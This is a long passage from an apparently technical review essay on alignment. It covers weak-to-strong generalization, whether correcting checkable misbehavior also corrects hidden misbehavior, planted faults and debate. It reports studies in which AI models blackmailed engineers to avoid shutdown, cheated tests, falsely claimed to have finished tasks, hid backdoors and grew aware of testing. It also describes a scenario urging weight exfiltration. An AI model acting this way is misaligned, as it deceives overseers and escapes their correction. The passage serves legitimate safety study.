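*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of learning from samples, to a family of proxies, so that a learner generalizes over requirements as well as examples. Each proxy has its own examples, its own measure of loss and a limit on acceptable loss. The theory addresses how many proxies a learner has to observe before it will do well on the rest of the family. For the coding agent, agreement with the test log could be one proxy and the absence of backdoors another. The guarantees depend on assumptions that connect the observed proxies to the unobserved ones, so they don't cover a requirement that lacks such a connection.

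### A student that is right 99.9% of the time

Suppose 100,000 of the million episodes are hard cases, and 100 of those contain a backdoor. A student that approves all 100 backdoors but judges the other 99,900 cases correctly is right on 99.9% of hard cases. If its teacher scored 60% on the hard cases and the ceiling is 100%, the student's PGR is 0.9975. An average over hard cases would not distinguish this student from one that makes 100 trivial mistakes.

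The UK AI Security Institute raises this problem in a post on its alignment agenda. It hopes to prove that certain training methods produce honest systems, but learning theory usually guarantees only a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error tolerance. Standard theory treats the failures as random draws from the data, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model can control which inputs it fails on.

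However, the backdoors can go unnoticed without the student controlling anything. The failures fall on dangerous cases because those cases lack a checkable signal. A model that deliberately chose its failures could do more damage, since it could also choose the most harmful moment to fail.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves a related result about objectives that approximate human values. However small the permitted mismatch, some objective within the limit leads to catastrophe when a system optimizes it. The proof constructs such an objective, which is not very natural, but doesn't show how likely training is to find one. Similarly, a bound of 0.1% allows a student that passes every backdoor but doesn't make that student likely. The likelihood depends on the labels and on what the student learned before, and labels that pass 99 of 100 backdoors increase it.

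### When a small error rate is tolerable

A small ε is tolerable if no small number of mistakes can do much harm. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, made this precise. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. After T decisions, the system's total loss compared with an aligned one should be at most of the order of

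ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision then falls toward zero as T grows. A system that meets a new kind of task may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up. The setting counts as low-stakes only if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake.

This argument assumes that the training objective is right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a version for an objective that leaves a share ε of decisions wrong:

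ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε × T

The second term doesn't shrink relative to T. With k = 1, ε = 0.1% and a million decisions, both terms equal 1,000ρ, ignoring constant factors. With 100 million decisions, the first is 10,000ρ and the second is 100,000ρ. Retraining doesn't remove these errors, because the objective doesn't count them as errors. That is acceptable if each one wastes a few minutes of a programmer's time, but not if one can give an attacker control of a hospital's computers.

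Buhl and colleagues work through a case where they think a small ε might be acceptable. An AI agent does research in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a report. The developers then reset the data center. The agent is trained through debate, in which AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a simulated human judge picks the winner. Because nobody knows where the judge fails, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. They then argue that sabotaging the research would take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many in one run.

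The argument depends on how the errors are spread across runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is ten. If errors fall at random, a run contains one on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But an agent that could control its errors might behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, with the same average rate of 0.1%. A useful guarantee would therefore have to limit the errors in each run. Buhl and colleagues aim for this by continuing to train the agent while it works, and they discuss ways the agent might still coordinate between runs. They also say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

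If Z is one, the whole approach fails, because a single error can cause the unacceptable outcome, and the chance of at least one error in a run of 1,000 actions is 63% even if errors are random. Buhl and colleagues suggest two possible ways forward. A system could generate many candidate actions and check them before taking one. They also write that people plausibly make fewer mistakes about severe matters, so that the remaining errors are inconsequential. The backdoor example has the opposite pattern, because the supervisor catches wrong test counts and misses backdoors.

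A learner could also ask for help when it is unsure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a setting where some mistakes are irreparable. Instead of adding up losses, it multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so a 99.9% chance per round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds.

They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online setting, the learner can ask less and less often while its loss relative to the mentor approaches zero. The mentor must still know what to do in the dangerous cases, and a supervisor who can't read code would let the backdoor through no matter how often the agent asked.

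### When teacher and student see different shares of rare cases

Liu and colleagues show that trying to solve the counting problem by collecting more rare cases for the student can backfire if the teacher's training data contained few such cases. In their model, a core feature determines the right answer, and a separate group feature determines whether an example belongs to the majority or the minority. In pictures of cows and camels, the core feature is the animal and the group feature is whether the background is typical.

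Let η_teacher be the minority's share of the correctly labeled data on which the teacher trains, η_student its share of the data on which the student trains, and η_test its share of the test data. Both models are linear regressions on features from pretraining. As the numbers of examples and core dimensions grow together, the first theorem gives the teacher's average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, as

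K × [p + (η_test − η_teacher)² × |μ_T|² / σ²]

K grows with the noise in the teacher's labels and shrinks as the teacher gets more labels. The number p is one plus the number of dimensions the teacher uses for the group feature. The vector μ_T points from the majority to the minority in those dimensions, and σ² is the variance within each group. The first term in the brackets measures how much label noise hurts performance, and the second measures how much training on a different mix of groups from the test mix hurts it.

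The second theorem gives the student's error as

K × [p′ + |(η_student − η_teacher) × μ_T + (η_test − η_student) × Ξμ_S|² / σ²]

plus a term that vanishes when pseudolabels are plentiful. Here μ_S is the student's counterpart to μ_T, and Ξ is a matrix that measures how similar the two models' group features are. If they have nothing in common, Ξ is zero and p′ is 1. Writing R for |μ_T|² / σ², the student's error is then

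K × [1 + (η_student − η_teacher)² × R]

In this case, the student can't represent how the teacher's errors vary with the background, so it learns their average over its own training data. That average is smallest when the student's data has the same mix of backgrounds as the teacher's.

Now take the example that Liu and colleagues mention, with η_teacher = 0.4, η_student = 0.1 and a test set that is half minority. The teacher's mix differs from the test mix by 0.1, which adds 0.01R to its error. The student's mix differs from the teacher's by 0.3, which adds 0.09R to the student's. The student's gain is therefore

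K × [(p − 1) − 0.08R]

The student's advantage over its teacher vanishes when R is 12.5 × (p − 1). When R is larger, the student does worse than its teacher, even with unlimited pseudolabels. The table gives an example for a teacher with p = 5, with all errors in units of K.

| R | Teacher | Student with a share of 0.1 | Student with a share of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
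| 100 | 6 | 10 | 1 |

The gain vanishes at R = 50, where the two groups are about seven standard deviations apart. When the groups are closer together, some gain remains despite the mismatch.

In this example, the student saw too few minority cases. The formula also applies when the student sees more of them than a biased teacher did. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the teacher's data, with p = 5 and R = 100. The teacher's error on the balanced test is 25.25. A student whose data is also 5% minority cases has an error of 1, while a student with balanced data has an error of 21.25. The second student still has a lower error than its teacher, but balancing its data removed most of the gain.

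### Adding rare cases to four image datasets

Liu and colleagues then tested this on four image datasets, using ten pairs of pretrained vision models and training only the last layer of each. In Waterbirds, water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. BFFHQ contains faces in which age and gender are strongly linked. ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object with matching backgrounds. They built the fourth, BG-COCO, by placing cats in indoor scenes and dogs in outdoor ones, with a few exceptions.

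They increased the minority's share of the student's data without changing the teacher or the total amount of data. The table shows how many of the ten pairs had a rise in the student's average accuracy gain when the teacher had trained on balanced data, and how many had a fall when it had trained on the original, unbalanced data. All test sets were balanced.

| Dataset | Minority in original data | Gain rose with balanced teacher | Gain fell with unbalanced teacher |
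|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Because the teacher stayed the same, a smaller gain means the student became less accurate. Accuracy on the group where the models did worst followed the same pattern on the three datasets with clearly defined groups. With an unbalanced teacher, the gain on that group fell in seven or eight of the ten pairs. Adding rare cases therefore tended to make the student worse at them, probably because the unbalanced teacher labels them badly and the student trains on those labels.

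The result is a tendency, and on most datasets two or three pairs went the other way. But a supervisor who has never learned to recognize backdoors is more like the unbalanced teacher than the balanced one. If that supervisor labeled a thousand more episodes with backdoors for the student, it would label most of them "fine."

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. After ordinary training on the teacher's labels, the student trains again on only the fraction of examples about which it is most confident. This second round uses a different loss, called generalized cross-entropy:

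loss = (1 − Pᵠ) / φ

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label, and φ is a setting between zero and one. As φ approaches zero, this becomes the standard cross-entropy loss. A larger φ weakens the influence of labels that the student finds implausible. With φ = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a 1% probability has only about 4% of its usual influence on training.

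They tried the remedy in 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of imbalance, and it improved average accuracy in 67. The table shows the mean relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a rise from 50% to 55% accuracy counts as 10%.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
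| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | – |

On Waterbirds, the remedy also improved accuracy more than the confidence loss from the 2023 experiments did.

When the teacher's data was unbalanced and the student's was balanced, choosing confident examples mattered more than changing the loss. Using all the examples instead lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while going back to standard cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1 point. Liu and colleagues say this is partly because dropping the less confident examples brought the student's data closer to the teacher's mix. On the datasets they examined, the student's most confident examples came almost entirely from the majority, and the teacher had nearly always labeled them correctly.

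The remedy therefore works partly by removing the rare cases again. This helps with birds because the majority examples also contain the bird, so a student can learn its shape and recognize it over any background. With backdoors, it would probably remove the one overlap point, and the student couldn't learn what a backdoor looks like from the remaining episodes. Liu and colleagues also tuned the method by trying many settings, and when they needed validation data, they set aside part of the balanced, correctly labeled test data. A supervisor has no such data for backdoors.

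### How far the image results carry over

In the theory, both teacher and student can represent the core feature exactly. With unlimited correct labels, the teacher would make no systematic mistakes in either group. It errs because its training labels are noisy and limited, and the student does better because it uses its data more efficiently. By contrast, the coding agent's supervisor can't represent the hard feature at all, however many examples it gets.

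The rare cases also differ between the two problems. A cow in a desert has the same shape as a cow in a pasture, so a model that has learned the core feature from common cases can use it on rare ones. A backdoor may have nothing in common with the faults visible in the log. Liu and colleagues therefore study an easier problem. The failures they find are a warning for the harder one, but the success of their remedy is weak evidence that it would work there.

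A mismatch between the share of backdoors in the supervisor's data and in the student's may matter little when backdoors are very rare. If both see episodes from the same agent, backdoors make up about 1 in 10,000 episodes in each set, so the shares match. The mismatch becomes a problem when someone deliberately adds rare cases to the student's data without also improving their labels. If the supervisor can't recognize backdoors, matching the shares only prevents an extra loss, because neither the supervisor nor the student can learn from its data what a backdoor is.

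### A link from pretraining

The student could still learn to catch backdoors if pretraining had already connected them to something the supervisor can check. Lang and colleagues' theorems allow this because two examples can count as neighbors if a pretrained model represents them similarly. The supervised data then doesn't need any examples that have both a backdoor and the checkable feature.

The SentenceBERT student relied on such a link to generalize from the two-word rule to film reviews that contain neither word. The bag-of-words student had the same labels but lacked this link.

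In the coding agent example, pretraining on code, security reports and discussions of fraud might have led the student to represent a concealed backdoor and a made-up test run similarly, as two ways of deceiving a developer. Labels on made-up test runs could then also teach it to flag backdoors. If 5% of the million episodes contained some ordinary deception that the log exposes, the student would have 50,000 useful labels instead of one.

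The connection would have to be specific enough to exclude legitimate remote-access features, whose code can look much like a backdoor. It would also have to hold despite the supervisor's mistakes, since a strong student could learn to copy the supervisor's exception for backdoors. The supervisor can't remove only the 99 mislabeled episodes, because they look the same as harmless ones. In practice, it would have to abstain on every episode it can't judge from the log and rely on pretraining for those.

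## Does correcting misbehavior that can be checked also correct the rest?

The backdoor calculations assumed that a fixed share of backdoors fail a security test. But developers also use the supervisor's judgments to reward and penalize the agent, and the supervisor can penalize only misbehavior that leaves a sign. Training therefore changes the share of remaining misbehavior that anyone can check.

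### How unequal correction changes the share

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1,000 episodes, and the misbehavior shows up in the log in half of them. If training cuts these checkable episodes to 1% of their former number and the hidden ones to 50%, then 5 checkable episodes and 250 hidden ones remain. Only about 2% of the misbehavior now shows up in the log, down from 50%.

Let v be the fraction of checkable misbehavior that survives training and h the fraction of hidden misbehavior that survives. Then

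odds of a signal after training = odds before × v / h

where the odds are the number of bad episodes with a signal divided by the number without one. If v equals h, the share stays the same no matter how strong the correction is. The share falls only when training corrects checkable misbehavior more than hidden misbehavior. The table keeps v at 1% and varies h.

| Hidden misbehavior that survives | Episodes with a signal | Episodes without | Share with a signal |
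|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| 50% | 5 | 250 | 2% |
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 1% | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The supervisor can't tell these rows apart, because the logged count falls from 500 to 5 in all of them. Before training, about one bad episode went undetected for each one the supervisor caught. After training, in the second row, 50 go undetected for each one caught. A supervisor who still relied on the old ratio would estimate 5 hidden episodes when there are 250.

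Harm can fall even when the share falls. In the second row, for example, there is half as much hidden misbehavior as before. Hidden misbehavior becomes more common only if h is above one, which can happen if, for example, the agent replaces one kind of misbehavior with another.

In every row, the next round of training has less to learn from because only 5 overlap points remain. The backdoors' signal started at 1%, and the same unequal cuts would lower that share to about 0.02%. A million episodes would then contain an expected 0.01 overlap points instead of one.

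### Why hidden errors might survive

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that hidden errors can accumulate in alignment research done by AI agents, even if the agents don't intend to hide them. The paper assumes that the agents aren't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of their own. It focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one.

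Developers train such agents partly on human approval. When a reviewer notices an error and marks the work down, training makes that kind of error rarer. An error the reviewer misses earns the same reward as correct work. With more training, the errors that remain are increasingly the kind that reviewers miss. In the table's terms, v becomes small while h stays near one, or rises if the missed errors make work look more convincing.

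Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't know to look for. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. Ten papers might all suggest that a new model is safe but rely on the same wrong assumption. In most fields, later experiments would expose the problem, but with a safety assessment, that might happen only after developers have deployed a dangerous model.

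The argument explains why h could exceed v but doesn't measure either. Bowkis and colleagues cite only errors that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Many errors therefore remain after training, but these figures don't measure how many more go unnoticed. The argument also depends on corrections having little effect beyond the errors they target. If a penalty for one careless claim makes an agent more careful in general, h will fall too.

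### Safety training that covered only chat

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. During reinforcement learning, models learned to reward hack, meaning that they got high scores without doing what the task was meant to require. They also began to misbehave in other ways. After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tasks where the models acted as agents.

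If chat and agentic tasks had each contributed half of the misbehavior, chat's share would have fallen from 50% to zero. But 70% is the highest figure among the agentic evaluations, so a typical h was probably lower. The researchers could score the agentic tasks too, so they measured how far correction spread beyond the tasks in the safety training, which isn't quite the same as how far it spreads beyond what a supervisor can check. The two are related because a supervisor has to recognize misbehavior before including it in safety training.

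In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Anthropic's production models. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chat without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this gap in training was largely responsible for the blackmail.

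The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in scenarios like those in the test. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts with better ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, so developers who looked only at the original test would have thought the problem was almost solved.

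Dubiński and colleagues ran small experiments on how this kind of gap can arise. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful chat and code with security flaws. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code. GPT-4.1's rate with the code-like format was 31.2%.

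In the code-like context, the models wrote bad code and also gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on unrelated topics. The good chat data had taught them to behave well in chat but had not removed their general tendency to misbehave elsewhere.

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained the model on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat. This worked much better. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on ordinary questions and fell to 0.41% with the code-like format. The correction was uneven, since that is still about ten times the rate on ordinary questions, but it carried over substantially to a context that the chat data didn't cover.

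### Narrow training with broad effects

The insecure code in these experiments comes from Betley and colleagues' 2025 work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of misbehavior makes it misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming (as described in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*).

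If training a model on one kind of misbehavior makes other kinds more likely, they probably share a cause inside the model, and correcting one kind might reduce the others. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a cause with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. They compared the features before and after training on insecure code or on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance.

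One feature, called the "toxic persona," usually responds to speech by morally questionable characters. It became more active in every misaligned model examined. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so the feature has a causal role in the behavior.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) adds that bad-advice training also weakens features associated with a helpful assistant. Strengthening the most important of these brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on training prompts and on evaluation prompts, but the resulting misbehavior varied across questions.

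Wang and colleagues then tried to correct the model trained on insecure code by training it further on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though health advice is unrelated to insecure code.

That is good news for a supervisor who can judge health advice but not code. However, the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had corrected the general malice more completely than the insecure coding that caused it. Some other kinds of misbehavior also remained above their original level. Similarly, a coding agent might stop lying about test runs and giving malicious answers, but still write more backdoors than it should.

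The misalignment in these experiments was recent and came from a narrow dataset, which may make it easier to undo. Wang and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean light training can correct every kind of misbehavior.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tried to spread good conduct instead of reversing bad conduct. They used 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data for conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution. On 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of this data, the model beat a baseline that had the same amount of training. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

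In a stricter test, the special data came only from health conversations. The model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and reward hacking in code. A supervisor who could grade health conversations might therefore reduce reward hacking in code without reading any code. But these are average improvements on known tests, so they don't show what happened to rare or severe misbehavior.

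Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI models that do well on one alignment test tend to do well on others. The average rank correlation between tests was only 0.107, though still more than chance would produce. One common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15 to 21% in shuffled data. Good conduct seems to have a shared component, but much of it is specific to each test.

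### Training against ten measurable failures

Chen and colleagues' work on automated research, discussed earlier, is the widest test of how far a correction spreads from one measure to another. Their AI agents developed training methods to correct ten failures in open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power seeking. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark doesn't improve.

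Each failure also had a hidden benchmark that the agents never saw, with a new dataset, scenario or format. For example, the agents worked on simple prompt injection attacks, where a text contains instructions that the model shouldn't follow, and the hidden benchmark placed such attacks in tasks with tools. For each of the ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than the baseline in almost all automated audits, where another AI model invented new scenarios.

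The improvement was larger for prompt injection than for deception. On the audits' scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 in three-turn conversations. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7. The deception benchmarks therefore helped reduce deception in new scenarios, but much of it remained.

The improvement spread much less when agents worked on a single benchmark. One method for prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmark it was developed for. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with three jailbreak benchmarks, which measure whether users can trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Each team of agents improved the score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks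 it had not seen was close to zero.

Some apparent improvement came from a model refusing more requests. In a separate run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to improve ten safety measures at once. The best acceptable submission scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. A supervisor who saw only the safety scores might mistake such refusals for better judgment.

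The main results are strong evidence that correction can spread from several tests of a failure to new tests of the same failure. They are weaker evidence about failures that nobody measures, because even the hidden benchmarks and audits tested for behavior that the agents had set out to correct and that someone could score. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a limitation, since agents then have no benchmark score to improve.

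### How correction can spread in one case and not another

The evidence is consistent if misbehavior has both a shared cause and context-specific causes. Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their results. Training can reduce the misbehavior a supervisor sees either by lowering the model's general tendency to misbehave or by teaching it to behave well in contexts where misbehavior gets penalized.

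Suppose the rate of misbehavior in any context is a shared tendency multiplied by a tendency specific to that context. Correcting checkable misbehavior then reduces hidden misbehavior only to the extent that it reduces the shared tendency. The table shows three ways to cut checkable misbehavior to 1% of its former level, starting from equal amounts of checkable and hidden misbehavior.

| Shared tendency falls to | Specific tendency falls to | Checkable misbehavior left | Hidden misbehavior left | Share with a signal |
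|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 2% | 33% |

Correcting the misbehavior that can be checked then also corrects the hidden misbehavior, because the model's representation links the two. The pretrained concept described earlier, which covers both backdoors and made-up test runs, is one such link. But training may not use a link even if it exists, because changing only the part specific to the checked context may be enough to satisfy the supervisor.

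The model also suggests why several benchmarks work better than one. Suppose misbehavior can be checked in K contexts, and gradient descent can change the shared and specific parts equally easily. Training in every checked context changes the shared part, but each specific part changes only through training in its own context. On a logarithmic scale, the shared part then accounts for K/(K + 1) of the reduction in checkable misbehavior. If training cuts checkable misbehavior to 1%, hidden misbehavior falls to 10% with one checked context and to about 2.5% with four.

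Chen and colleagues' results with a single benchmark were worse, since almost nothing carried over. This suggests that specific solutions may be easier to learn in practice than shared ones. The study's scoring rule also mattered, because a method could not succeed by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

The content of the training examples matters, as does the number of contexts they cover. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on chats without tools in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. The user faced the dilemma, not the model. Yet 3 million tokens of these chats reduced misalignment in the agentic scenarios about as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did. The model also did better on a broader audit. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic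 had written for it. Misalignment then rose from about 1% to 19%.

So the effects of chat training can spread to agentic tasks, and the 70% from the earlier Anthropic study isn't a fixed limit. Explaining why an action is right may affect the shared part more than giving examples of right actions, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of other improvements in the answers.

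Attempts to influence the shared part earlier in training have had mixed results. Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents about its intended values and found that later training on simple, single-turn chats could then improve its behavior in complex agentic tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI affected behavior close to the training data, but the models were indistinguishable from the baseline on agentic evaluations. The two studies used different documents and different later training, so we can't tell which difference led to the conflicting results.

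### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would measure v and h on tasks where experts can check misbehavior that the supervisor can't. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge and hard for anyone else. Researchers could train an agent on a non-specialist's judgments and have specialists count the errors that the non-specialist can and can't check, before and after training. Correction spreads evenly if h is close to v, and hardly at all if h stays near one while v falls.

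To learn why correction fails to spread, researchers would also have to vary the context separately from whether the supervisor can check the behavior. During training, they would correct only checkable misbehavior in chat. They would then test for both checkable and uncheckable misbehavior, in chat and in a second context.

| | Checkable | Hidden from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Training corrects this directly | Tests whether correction spreads within a context |
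| Agentic tasks | Tests whether correction spreads to a new context | Tests both at once |

If hidden errors persist in chat, selection by the supervisor is the more likely explanation. If they disappear in chat but both hidden and checkable errors persist in agentic tasks, the context is the main barrier, and adding agentic examples that the supervisor can check should also reduce the hidden errors. Studies so far have mostly compared the two cells in the left column.

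Internal features could provide separate evidence of whether correction works through the shared tendency. If it does, features such as the toxic persona should become less active in hidden cases too, and strengthening them again should bring back both the checkable and the hidden misbehavior. If the features return to normal but the hidden misbehavior continues, that misbehavior has another cause. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their behavioral test showed no misalignment. So passing a behavioral test doesn't show that the shared tendency is gone.

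Researchers could also spread the same amount of training data across more contexts. Hidden misbehavior should then fall if it has the same cause as the misbehavior that training corrects. If it doesn't fall, the causes are probably different.

All of these tests require enough hidden misbehavior to count. If backdoors are as rare as in the earlier example, specialists who read 10,000 random episodes before training would find one on average. After a correction that halved the rate, they would find an average of 0.5 in the same number of episodes, so they could not tell whether anything had changed. Researchers would instead have to measure how correction spreads among more common failures, then decide whether backdoors are similar enough to respond in the same way.

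## How can missing overlap be supplied or detected?

A student can learn to recognize hidden faults from correct labels on a few of them, but ordinary training episodes rarely provide any. Developers can create more of these labels by planting faults or by helping the supervisor find them. They can also try to rely on the consistency of the model's beliefs instead of labels. If these methods fail, developers would still want to know how many faults the supervisor is missing.

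### Planting faults on purpose

If an expert adds a backdoor to an agent's code and leaves the agent's report unchanged, the report becomes dishonest. The supervisor can learn this from the expert's notes instead of the log, without reading the code, so every planted backdoor is an overlap point. In the earlier example, 1 in 10,000 episodes has a backdoor and 1% of those leave a sign in the log, so 500 planted backdoors would provide as many overlap points as about 500 million ordinary episodes.

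If the student is the agent itself, developers would build whole situations instead of editing programs. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes generating many scenarios around important decisions. In one, a user argues convincingly that the model should help copy its own weights out of the developer's control. Developers would vary both the kind of decision and irrelevant details such as context and length. The post compares this to teaching a network to recognize forks. A network trained only on forks with three to five tines will probably fail on one with two or six, so the training set should include those too. According to the post, little work has tested the idea on alignment.

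Built cases may have features that real ones lack, and a student can learn those instead. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset with this problem. It contains sequences of ten commands in which GPT-4o mini either worked honestly on a task or secretly tried to download and run dummy malware. A monitoring system had replaced some suspicious commands with commands from a weaker model. In the final dataset, 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one replacement, and none of the malicious ones did. A classifier that recognized only the weaker model's commands could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.79 without learning anything about malware, because it would be right about every malicious sequence and 58% of the safe ones.

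Experts can reduce this problem by making harmless edits of the same size and style to other programs, so that signs of editing don't predict the label. But they can only balance the features they think of.

The model may also detect that a situation is artificial. In a comment on the proposal to broaden training, a reader wrote that developers seemed to have done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became more aware of being tested. The post's author agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired and suggested that more varied contexts might help. This was an informal exchange, not an experiment, but it points to a real difficulty. The author also thinks a network has probably learned to represent "honesty when someone can tell" separately from honesty in general. Someone can check every planted case, so both versions fit the labels. Adding planted cases doesn't favor the general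 version as long as the model can distinguish them from real ones. Making the cases more realistic may therefore matter more than adding to their number.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists as an open problem whether an AI system contains enough information to construct the contexts in which it would behave maliciously. If it does, developers could use those contexts to make training data more like deployment.

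### Giving the supervisor a critic

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work. For the report about the database tables, a critic could suggest starting the program with an empty database and listing the tables. The supervisor tries this, sees no tables and labels the report dishonest without reading the setup routine, so the hard-only point becomes an overlap point.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. (This is not the Lang of the expansion theorems.) Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, argued for opposite answers to each question over three turns. They trained the weak teacher, Qwen-7B, on correct labels with the debate transcript added to each question. They trained four such teachers, each on a different set of debates, and averaged their predictions to label data for the student. An earlier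 paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), also had a weak model read a debate before labeling data for a strong one.

| Dataset | Teacher without debate | Student, plain labels | Student, debate labels | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
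| CosmosQA (commonsense) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| AnthropicHH (preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The increases in PGR look large because the gap between teacher and ceiling was only 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points. Debate raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points. On the preference data, even the ceiling model did barely better than chance, so a PGR of 0.70 there is almost meaningless.

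Most of the gain came from averaging teachers that had read different debates. Debate improved the student's accuracy by at most 0.2 points with a single teacher, and by at most 0.3 with four teachers that had all read the same debates. PGR is also measured from the teacher without debate, so the table doesn't show how much the student improved on the teachers that had read debates. Those teachers had correct labels for the same kinds of question, so they had no blind spot like the supervisor's. The experiment shows that debate can improve weak labels a little, but not that it can supply missing overlap.

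### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic improves a weak judge's labels. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's defense.

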